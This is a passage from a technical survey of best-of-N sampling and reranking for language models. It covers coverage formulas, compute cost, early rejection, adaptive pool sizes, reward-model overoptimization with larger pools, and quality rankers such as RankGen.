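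According to the appendix, each pool held ten samples. For sentiment, the program kept the best text from each of three pools, so a perfect discriminator would succeed as often as the coverage formula predicts. For topics, it kept the best three texts from a single pool, which is harder. If the pool contains K texts on the topic, at most min(K, 3) of the three returned texts can be on topic. With a base rate of 11.1%, the coverage of a pool is 69%, but even with a perfect discriminator, only 36% of the returned texts would be on topic.

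The last column below gives this ceiling for each attribute, assuming that its base rate is the same for every opening:

| Attribute | Unchanged | Ranking | Ceiling for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 4.4% | 5.0% | 15% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 7.4% | 17% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 11.2% | 22% |
| Space | 7.2% | 5.0% | 24% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 15.6% | 27% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 35.6% | 61% |
| Science | 24.4% | 28.9% | 71% |
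| Positive sentiment | 3.7% | 28.1% | 31% |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8% | 54.8% | 99% |

The base rate can't be the main explanation. Positive sentiment has the lowest base rate in the table but gained the most from ranking, 24.4 points, while science gained 4.5 points with a base rate more than six times as high.

Part of the difference comes from the selection rule. If the program had kept three positive texts from one pool, the maximum would have been 12%, below the 28.1% it achieved. But even allowing for the rule, topic ranking achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

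The topic score is the more likely cause. It adds up the probabilities that the generator gives to the words on the topic's list, and many of those words are ambiguous. The military list includes "general", "major", "leave" and "private", and the politics list includes "order", "primary" and "brief". A text can score well on such words without being about the army or the government.

The steered samples provide a better test because coverage was no longer a problem. With 46.9% of them already on topic, a perfect discriminator could have put about 97% of the returned texts on topic. Ranking with the word lists added only 4.8 points, so the lists made little use of the richer pool. Ranking with the sentiment classifier added 34.1 points to steering, more than the 22.2 it had added to the unchanged model.

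Uneven base rates may also have lowered the ceiling, since some openings suit a topic better than others. But they could explain the 15.8% on their own only if they were extremely uneven. For example, about 16% of the combinations of opening and topic would have to produce on-topic text 70% of the time, and the rest never. That is implausible for openings like "In summary".

These calculations are rough because the human figures are not exact base rates. The 3.7% for positive sentiment comes from 5 of 135 comparisons, and if the true rate were 7%, the ceiling would be 52%. The judgements also depended on which text annotators saw alongside the one they were judging. Annotators found the wanted sentiment in texts from combined steering and ranking in 73.7% of these comparisons, but in only 61.1% when the other text came from another steering method. The unchanged samples also reused the random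 seeds behind the winning steered texts, so they were not fully random.

### What a larger pool costs

The generator has to write N texts, so the computation grows almost in proportion to N. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations per token as

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. The program needs to process the prompt only once, because all the samples share it, but it pays for every generated token N times. The discriminator then has to read N texts as well.

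Generating more candidates doesn't necessarily take longer, because a graphics processor (GPU) can write many texts in parallel. Sun and colleagues fitted 120 candidates on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At that limit, best-of-480 needs either four such GPUs or four times as long as best-of-120.

With the same amount of computation, a smaller generator can produce a larger pool of samples. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on this basis. The smaller model always had higher coverage on two sets of maths word problems and one of formal proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming. In a test on real software bugs, five attempts per bug with the cheap DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. The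 models and prices are from 2024, and the comparison works only because the tests that came with the code could identify a correct fix.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N finishes every candidate, including those that start badly. Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses the reward model to drop them partway:

1. Start far more candidates than the GPU could hold as complete texts.
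2. When its memory is nearly full, score the unfinished texts and stop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half.
3. Continue with the rest, and repeat step 2 whenever memory runs short.
4. Return the finished text with the highest score.

The method relies on early scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at the first check would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still returned the same text. This figure is idealized because no one can know the eventual winner in advance.

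On a standard set of user requests with the original Llama-3-8B, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. The version tuned to follow instructions benefited less because its answers were shorter, which left fewer chances to stop generating a candidate early.

A higher reward doesn't guarantee a better text, so GPT-4-Turbo also compared the results with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three generators, it preferred the answers from speculative rejection over those from best-of-120 66% of the time, and the answers from best-of-3,840 63% of the time. With Mistral-7B as the generator, best-of-3,840 did better than speculative rejection, at 76% against 69%.

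How much computation a developer can save by rejecting texts early depends on the attribute. Toxicity may be obvious in the first sentence, while an error in a calculation may not appear until the last line. Most reward models are trained on complete texts, so their scores for fragments may be unreliable. Sun and colleagues expect the link between early and final scores to vary by prompt, and suggest adjusting the share of rejected texts accordingly.

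### A different N for each prompt

A fixed N wastes samples on easy prompts and gives too few to hard ones. For a yes-or-no attribute, a program can stop at the first sample that passes. With a base rate of 25% and a limit of 16 samples, this takes about four draws on average and has the same coverage as always drawing 16.

When scores vary by degree, the program has to determine whether another sample is worth the extra computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) tested a rule that uses the scores so far to estimate how much better the next one might be. The rule reached the same quality as a fixed N with 15% to 35% fewer samples, and the reduction was largest at the strictest quality targets.

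When the total number of samples is fixed, one must also decide how to divide them among prompts. *AdaBoN* (2025) first draws a small batch for every prompt, then uses the scores to divide up the rest. In a worked example with two prompts and 50 samples in total, this method averages 1.87 successes, compared with 1.72 when each prompt gets 25. Without any information about the prompts, an even split has the best worst-case result.

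*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports better accuracy than its fixed-budget baselines with fewer than eight samples per prompt on average. But its method also changes how the program chooses among the answers, so the gain isn't due to the flexible budget alone.

Drawing samples one at a time also makes the user wait. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) argues that on servers that generate samples in parallel, halving the computation is rarely worth doubling the response time. One compromise is to draw samples in batches and decide after each batch whether to continue. Another is to train a model that predicts from the prompt how many samples to draw, but developers must retrain it for each new generator or type of task.

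For rare attributes, a small first batch gives little information. Twenty misses in a row are compatible with a base rate anywhere from zero to 14%, so they don't show whether a few more samples would help or the whole budget would be wasted.

### Pools of thousands and more

Brown and colleagues measured coverage in pools of up to 10,000 samples. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved a set of competitive programming problems at an average rate of 0.02% per attempt and reached 7.1% coverage after 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, which is even smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH problems. These are large gains, but the coverage formula would predict 86% for Gemma and practically 100% for Pythia if applied to their average base rates.

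The shortfall comes from differences between problems, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show with data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. For any one problem, the formula holds, and once coverage is high,

−log(coverage) ≈ (1 − p)^N

This falls exponentially as N grows. But for the average coverage of the whole set, they found a much slower power law,

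−log(average coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the problems. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples, and halving it again takes another factor of four.

The power law arises because the easy problems are solved early. After 1,000 samples, nearly every problem with a base rate of 1% has a solution, so further progress depends on problems with much lower rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of base rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions only such a density produces a power law. Progress is faster on a set without this tail of very hard problems.

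Some problems may have a base rate of exactly zero. If they make up a share π₀ of the set, average coverage cannot exceed 1 − π₀, as Bay and Yearick point out. In tests by Brown and colleagues, none of the eight Pythia models solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training data contained little code. The base rates may still have been above zero, since 10,000 failures on a problem are compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%.

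Schaeffer and colleagues predict the coverage of a large pool from a small one by fitting a curve to the base rates of the individual problems. The fit includes an estimate of how many rates are too close to zero to measure. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting the coverage curve directly.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) objects that such forecasts depend on the assumed curve. If p is the chance that one sample solves a given problem, the coverage of N samples depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N across the problems. Drawing n samples per problem reveals only the averages up to p^n, however many problems the test includes. Two sets of problems can therefore have identical results at 100 samples per problem and different coverage at 10,000. The forecasts may still be accurate, but a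 small number of samples per problem can't confirm them.

The largest pools of samples come from programming. DeepMind's AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), generated up to millions of programs per problem. To keep the programs varied, its developers generated half in Python and half in C++, used a fairly high sampling temperature, and included random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts. Each prompt also asked for a correct solution, a label the model had learned from a mix of correct and incorrect programs.

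AlphaCode ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of the programs. If 1% of programs passed on every problem, 299 samples would almost always include one that passes. But for about 10% of the problems, AlphaCode never found a program that passed.

Tens of thousands of programs could still remain, but the system could submit only ten. It ran the programs on new inputs generated by another model, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. The largest groups came first because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

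Few attributes have tests that a program can run. On MATH, Brown and colleagues used a reward model or a majority vote to choose the answer. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

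## When a larger pool makes the result worse

A larger pool is more likely to contain a text with the attribute, but also more likely to contain one that lacks it and still scores high. Best-of-N selects by score alone, so it may return the text that lacks the attribute. With an imperfect discriminator, extra samples can therefore stop helping or even make the result worse.

### Resampling until a text passes

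Suppose the discriminator only passes or fails each text, and the program draws texts until one passes. Besides the base rate p, two numbers matter. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts with the attribute that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without it that pass. A single draw has the attribute and passes with probability p × TPR. It lacks the attribute and passes with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The program discards all other draws, so the share of returned texts that have the attribute, or the precision, is

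precision = p × TPR / ( p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR )

The formula for precision doesn't include the number of tries. With a base rate p of 1%, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the precision is 16%. Allowing 20,000 tries instead of 20 makes it more likely that some text passes, but about five in six of the returned texts will still lack the attribute. The same discriminator would reach a precision of 95% if half of the generator's texts had the attribute. At a base rate of 1%, reaching that precision would require cutting its FPR from 5% to 0.05%.

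In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They counted a program as passing if it succeeded on the original tests, and as correct if it also succeeded on a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single attempt, so no number of tries would let those models match it.

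Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. Part of the gap may arise simply because weaker models submit more wrong programs, so more of these pass even when the tests are equally good. If every correct program passes and 10% of wrong ones do, the formula gives a precision of 98% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 81% for one that is right 30% of the time.

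Poor tests caused much of the problem. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed also tended to be less readable. For example, they ignored the requested naming style more often than correct programs.

### Why later tries are less reliable

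For a single task, the precision is the same on the first try and the hundredth. Across a set of tasks, it falls as the program is allowed more tries, because the easy tasks are finished early and mostly hard ones remain. Suppose half of the tasks have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 1%, with the same TPR and FPR as before:

| Tries allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
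|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 3.7% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 21.6% | 27.3% |
| 100 | 55.5% | 44.4% | 0.1% |

Going from 10 tries to 100 adds 4.4 percentage points of correct answers and 22.8 points of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a text is worthwhile only when the precision is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, that threshold is 80%, so the program should keep trying on the easy tasks and give up on the hard ones. If it can't tell which tasks are easy, it has to stop early on all of them.

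Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task, then simulated different limits on the number of tries with several values of c. At c = 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the simulation put no penalty on computation. With larger penalties for errors, the best choice was sometimes not to try at all. The Code Llama models lost precision much more slowly than Llama-3.1-70B and could use far more tries when the penalty was small. The researchers couldn't explain this difference.

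### The average quality at each score

Most discriminators give graded scores, and then N does affect the quality of what comes out. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of texts at quantile u of the score distribution. The winner of a pool of N has the density N u^(N−1) over quantiles, as before, so the average true quality of the returned text is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Whether or Where?* to study when best-of-N fails, building on work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025). As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a fault confined to that 1% can matter more than the discriminator's performance on the other 99%.

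Here is an invented case. Suppose that true quality rises evenly from 0 to 0.99 over the lowest 99% of scores, and that the top 1% of scores all belong to worthless texts with a quality of 0. Then

V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

A single sample has an average quality of 0.49. Best-of-10 raises this to 0.81, which is about the highest average any pool size reaches. Best-of-100 gives 0.36, lower than for a single sample, and best-of-1,000 gives almost zero. Yet the discriminator would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test, since it puts 98% of random pairs in the right order and goes wrong only when one of the two texts comes from the top 1%.

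The effect of adding one more sample is

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

The new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The factor u^N is the probability that the first N samples all fall below quantile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one lands above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so whether adding a sample to a pool of 99 helps or hurts depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

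Gui and colleagues prove that V can't fall unless Q falls somewhere, and that V never has more peaks and dips than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same, only rises, or only falls, so a developer can safely stop at the first N where V stops improving. They also prove that a fault in the top share δ of scores can change V(N) by at most N × δ times the range of quality. A fault in the top 0.1% thus has little effect on the result from a pool of 10 but can ruin the result from a pool of several thousand, so tests with small pools don't show that larger ones are safe.

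### Three kinds of error

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often the discriminator makes very large errors. Suppose that a text's score is its true quality r plus a random error that has nothing to do with r. Let good texts have r = 1 and bad ones r = 0. A good text needs an error of s − 1 to reach the score s, while a bad one needs an error of s. If f is the density of the errors, then by Bayes' rule

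odds that a text scoring s is good = odds for a random text × f(s − 1) / f(s)

At high scores, everything depends on how fast f falls:

- For normally distributed errors with variance 1, the ratio is exp(s − 1/2), which grows without limit. Very large errors are so rare that the highest scores almost always belong to good texts.
- For Laplace errors, whose density falls in proportion to exp(−|error|/b), the ratio is exp(1/b) for every score above 1. A higher score then gives no further information, so quality reaches a plateau.
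- For heavy-tailed errors such as those of Student's t-distribution, the density falls only like a power of the error, and the ratio returns to 1. An extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and good texts are hardly more likely than bad ones to have one.

The table shows the share of good texts at different scores if 20% of all texts are good. The Laplace errors have b = 1, and the t-distribution has three degrees of freedom.

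| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52.8% | 95.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Student's t | 43.4% | 35.2% | 27.3% | 20.7% |

With t-distributed errors, best-of-N at first improves on a random sample, then loses the whole gain as N grows, though the loss can appear only at very large N. In simulations with pools of up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues saw a clear decline for t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually return to the average.

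None of these errors can make the result worse than a random sample in the long run, because they are independent of quality. Errors can do so if the discriminator is more erratic on bad texts. A sentiment classifier might score ordinary reviews consistently but give garbled ones scores ranging from very low to very high. The top of a large pool would then consist mostly of garbled reviews, even if the errors were normally distributed. In one such simulation, best-of-N ended up worse than random selection. In another simulation where the result declined, the discriminator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

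### From a peak at 400 to a law of overoptimization

In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues found that their maths verifier's accuracy fell once the pool grew beyond 400 candidates per problem. They suggest that larger pools were more likely to include "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These solutions came from ordinary sampling and were not deliberately designed to do this, but the ranking selected them.

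Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer gave better results than using only the top-ranked one. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. A single overrated solution can't decide the outcome this way unless others make the same mistake. But voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for stories or restaurant reviews.

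A later verifier showed a milder effect. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a generator over three rounds on its own correct solutions, and used DPO to train a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. On the school maths problems, ranking with this verifier clearly beat majority voting for pools of up to 64 candidates, but its lead shrank slightly in larger pools. Hosseini and colleagues compare this to the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw, but a shrinking lead is weaker evidence that larger pools hurt than a fall in accuracy is.

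They also trained a verifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues on the same data, and it stopped benefiting from extra candidates after four. The original kept improving up to 400 on the same kind of problem, so the useful pool size depends heavily on how a verifier is trained. Weighting votes by the verifier's scores, similar to the remedy that worked for Cobbe and colleagues, did not help here.

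Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Testing pools of many sizes with human raters would have been too expensive, so a large reward model took the raters' place:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true quality of every text.
2. It compared pairs of answers from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, producing 100,000 labels.
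3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.
4. They selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold score of the winners.

The gold score first rose with N and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's own, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β d)

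where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing pools of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still fitted.

The formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Under this law, a pool several times too large therefore wastes a lot of computation but loses little of the gain. If the peak comes at 4 nats, for example, the best pool size is about 150. A pool of about 8,100 has a divergence of 8 nats and keeps 83% of the maximum gain, and the gain reaches zero only at about 24 million candidates.

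Larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimization lowered the gold score less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

Random noise can't fully explain these curves. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score is a straight line in the proxy score, with slope

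Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. The slope is never negative, so this kind of error can reduce the benefit of selection but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the worse results to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen models trained against a reward model write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

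The gold model makes the measurements possible but also limits what they show. It labelled the training data, so the proxies learned from the same standard used to evaluate them. Human labels add another source of error, because raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this error, so real discriminators may do worse than the proxies did.

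### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, their theory gives the largest possible gain as roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) )

The first term follows from the number of texts that can be compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts. The theory assumes that each text's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparing some texts gives no information about the others. At best, the comparisons find the highest-quality text among those 2M, and its expected quality grows with √(log M).

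Real reward models do generalize from one text to another, so the rule might not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any pool size. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. That difference was not significant, but the difference for each of the two larger proxies was. The rule also held fairly well when random noise changed a third of the labels.

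Under either curve, further progress requires far more comparisons. To repeat the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 150 million under the log M curve, or 1.2 billion under the square-root curve.

The theory also suggests that K should grow with log M. Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, the best pool size would then grow roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. A developer with ten times as much preference data could use a pool about ten times as large before overoptimization began.

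### Six failures in 65 tests

Gui and colleagues checked how common it is for existing reward models to fail in a large pool, which the studies above can make seem inevitable. They used public data with 32 answers per prompt from each of four generators. The five tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following, and the programming tasks of MBPP, all with answers that a program could check. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

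For each pair, the researchers compared the highest-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. The top eighth was worse in only six pairs, all on the programming task. One of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, improved accuracy when choosing between two candidates, but accuracy then fell by 5.9 percentage points between N = 2 and N = 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start. Best-of-32 was less accurate than a single sample by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the failure.

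This is good evidence that ranking a few dozen candidates is usually safe outside programming. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a pool of 32 provides almost no information about the top 1% of scores. This test could not have detected the peak that Cobbe and colleagues found at 400 candidates.

Larger pools had mixed effects. Gui and colleagues also had one generator write 256 answers to each problem in two maths sets, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline. One of them, Tulu, did decline when it was given only the answer, with accuracy peaking at N = 4 and 6 points lower at N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy more than the missing question did.

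Schweisthal and colleagues, however, did find a decline in maths. They drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 school maths problems from three generators and ranked them with a reward model called OASST-RM-2.1. For all three generators, accuracy peaked and then fell as N grew, while the top-ranked answer's score kept rising. The decline can therefore occur outside code, but not every reward model shows it at the pool sizes people normally use. It depends on the combination of generator, task and discriminator, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use.

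### Is best-of-N the right method in theory?

Suppose a developer has found the best N. Could a cleverer selection rule still do better with the same samples and scores? Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), answer yes. Sriraman and Block answer that best-of-N is essentially as good as any rule. Block is an author of both papers, and the two results don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions:

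| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against a generator sample |
| Discriminator's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of random pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance from generator to target model | χ² divergence, an average of squared probability ratios | Amount by which the target's probabilities exceed M times the generator's |
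| Verdict on best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

How well best-of-N does depends mostly on whether the goal is average reward or win rate. If ordinary answers are worth between 0 and 1 but one in a thousand is worth 100, a rule that misses the exceptional answers loses nearly all of the possible average reward. Its win rate barely falls, because an answer that beats 99% of the others still wins 99% of comparisons. The proofs against best-of-N rely on such rare, valuable answers. This can't happen when an answer is simply right or wrong, and in that case both papers find best-of-N with a well-chosen N to be optimal.

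The proof of the positive result uses ε, the share of random pairs that the discriminator puts in the wrong order. Best-of-N makes no text more than N times as probable as the generator does, so it can raise the rate of these mistakes to at most N × ε. A larger N makes it easier to match a good target model but raises this limit, and the best N balances the two effects. Sriraman and Block prove that every other selection rule faces essentially the same trade-off. In the earlier example with a worthless top 1%, ε is about 2%. The limit is then 20% for N = 10, but it exceeds 100% for N = 100, so it guarantees nothing.

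Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal, because most reward models learn from comparisons and no one observes a "true" numerical reward. Their argument is convincing for tone or style but less convincing for safety, where one dangerous answer may do more harm than a thousand slightly clumsy ones, even though win rate counts each as a single loss. A good win rate can therefore hide a high average harm, which is what matters for such attributes.

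Both papers agree that plain best-of-N gets worse if N is too large, and each offers a rule that avoids this. The one from Huang and colleagues is pessimistic: it penalizes selections that make some texts much more probable than they are under the generator. Sriraman and Block have a simpler version:

1. Draw N texts and score them.
2. Keep the N/M texts with the highest scores, where M is a fixed number.
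3. Return one of these at random.

With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the program returns a random text from the top 100. However large N is, no text becomes much more than M times as probable as it was under the generator, so drawing more samples does no harm. In the example with the worthless top 1%, this rule gives an average quality of about 0.85, compared with almost zero for best-of-1,000 and 0.81 for best-of-10. The developer still has to choose M, and a bad choice causes the same problems as a bad N. For this reason, Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method.

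### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is a smaller pool. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of their 65 pairs in half. If the top eighth of answers on one half was worse than average, they chose the best N on that half and tested it on the other. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs. Nearly all of this gain came from the six failing pairs, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points on average.

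A weighted draw, soft best-of-N with ranks in place of scores, did nearly as well without singling out the failing pairs. It gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the failing pairs, and the difference between the two methods was within the noise. Pairwise accuracy predicted which pairs needed a smaller N about as well as the test of the top eighth did. A developer who has labelled answers can therefore start with pairwise accuracy, but the example with a worthless top 1% shows why it isn't enough for large pools.

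Setting N this way requires many labelled answers per prompt, and so does HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues for tuning N. Companies more often have logs with one answer per prompt and one outcome, such as whether the user was satisfied. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate V(N) from such logs:

1. For each logged prompt, draw a set of fresh answers from the generator and score them.
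2. Use these scores to find the quantile u of the logged answer.
3. Train a model to predict the outcome of an answer, and use it to estimate the average outcome of best-of-N on the fresh answers.
4. Correct this estimate by adding the average of N u^(N−1) × (actual outcome − predicted outcome) over the logged answers.

The weight N u^(N−1) depends only on the answer's rank, so the method works without the generator's probabilities. A developer can reuse the same fresh answers for every value of N and choose the N with the highest estimate. A more cautious developer can choose the N whose improvement over a single sample has the highest lower confidence bound, and use N = 1 if no bound is positive.

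In tests on synthetic data and school maths problems, Schweisthal and colleagues report accurate estimates and effective choices of N. The method has less usable data for large pools, where overoptimization is most likely, because only logged answers near the top of the score range get much weight. By a standard formula for weighted averages, n logged answers carry about as much information as n(2N − 1)/N² equally weighted ones. For 1,000 answers, that is 190 at N = 10 but only 20 at N = 100.

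Pessimistic selection has a stronger theoretical guarantee than best-of-N but has performed less well in practice. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the pessimistic rule in Huang and colleagues' experiments, either by giving better results or by needing fewer samples. Sriraman and Block also prove that the pessimistic rule can be far worse on win rate than their own rule. The main advantage of the pessimistic rule is that a developer can increase N without making the result worse.

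Best-of-Tails, a method published in 2026 by Hsu and colleagues, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the discriminator's scores is and uses that estimate to set how pessimistically it selects. It needs no labelled outcomes, so it takes much less work to apply. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare it fairly with a smaller N because their data lacked some of the quantities it uses. But they did test a simpler measure of how spread out the top scores were, and it predicted failures worse than chance. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the top texts are good or the discriminator has greatly overrated them.

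Ensembles can reduce the scoring errors themselves. The program scores each text with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score, so that a text wins only if most or all of the models rate it highly. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A 2023 study that Gui and colleagues cite found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of its title. The models are likely to share mistakes that come from biased labels, so averaging the scores won't remove those mistakes.

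## What selection costs in fluency and diversity

Every candidate in a pool is an ordinary sample from the generator, so a fluent generator produces a mostly fluent pool. Ranking leaves the wording of these samples unchanged, whereas steering the generator as it writes can push it into phrases it would hardly ever produce. This may explain why only the steered texts lost fluency in the GPT-2 tests by Dathathri and colleagues.

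### When the winner is badly written

Selection can still favour the worst writing in the pool. Suppose a share g of the generator's samples are garbled. If garbled texts score like any others, the same share of the selected texts will be garbled, whatever N is. If they always score highest, best-of-N returns one whenever the pool contains one, and the share rises to

1 − (1 − g)^N

This is the coverage formula applied to garbled texts instead of good ones. With g = 1%, at worst 10% of outputs are garbled for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. If a higher temperature raises g to 5%, the worst case for N = 10 is 40%. Real discriminators fall between the two cases. A sentiment classifier may give "amazing, amazing, amazing" a near-perfect score, and a topic score that counts listed words rises each time a text repeats one.

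The repetition filter from those tests is a simple safeguard that discards texts with a low average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 before ranking. "Great food great food great food great food" has eight words but only two distinct words, two distinct pairs and two distinct triples, so its average is 0.25. "Good soup and good bread and good wine" also has eight words but averages 0.71. A single cut-off works only for texts of similar length, and the filter misses odd phrasing and texts that repeat the same point in different words.

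### RankGen: ranking for quality itself

A discriminator can also learn to recognise good continuations. *RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder that turns an opening passage and a possible continuation into two vectors. The score is their dot product, which is large when the vectors point the same way. Training raised the score of the true continuation and lowered the scores of two kinds of wrong ones: passages from elsewhere in the same document, which are fluent but don't follow, and continuations written by a language model, which are on topic but may be repetitive or contain made-up claims.

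Language models are bad at telling the true continuation of a text from a false one. Given an opening from Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL gave the true continuation a higher probability than a random passage from the same article only 63% of the time, while people chose correctly 91% of the time. When the alternative was machine-written, GPT-2 XL gave the human text a higher probability only 26.5% of the time.

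The main test used four generators, with openings from Wikipedia and from old books. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones, here on a scale up to 100:

| Method | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at every step | 15.4 |
| One top-p sample | 77.3 |
| Lowest perplexity of 20 samples | 65.2 |
| Most words shared with the opening, of 20 | 79.7 |
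| Highest RankGen score of 20 | 83.4 |
| RankGen with beam search | 85.0 |

The often-quoted comparison of 85.0 with 77.3 comes from the beam search version, which ranks partial texts every 20 tokens. Ranking 20 complete texts achieved about four-fifths of that gain and took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.8 for one sample and 5.9 for beam search. For a generator already fine-tuned on the books, ranking improved the score on book openings only from 92.6 to 93.6.

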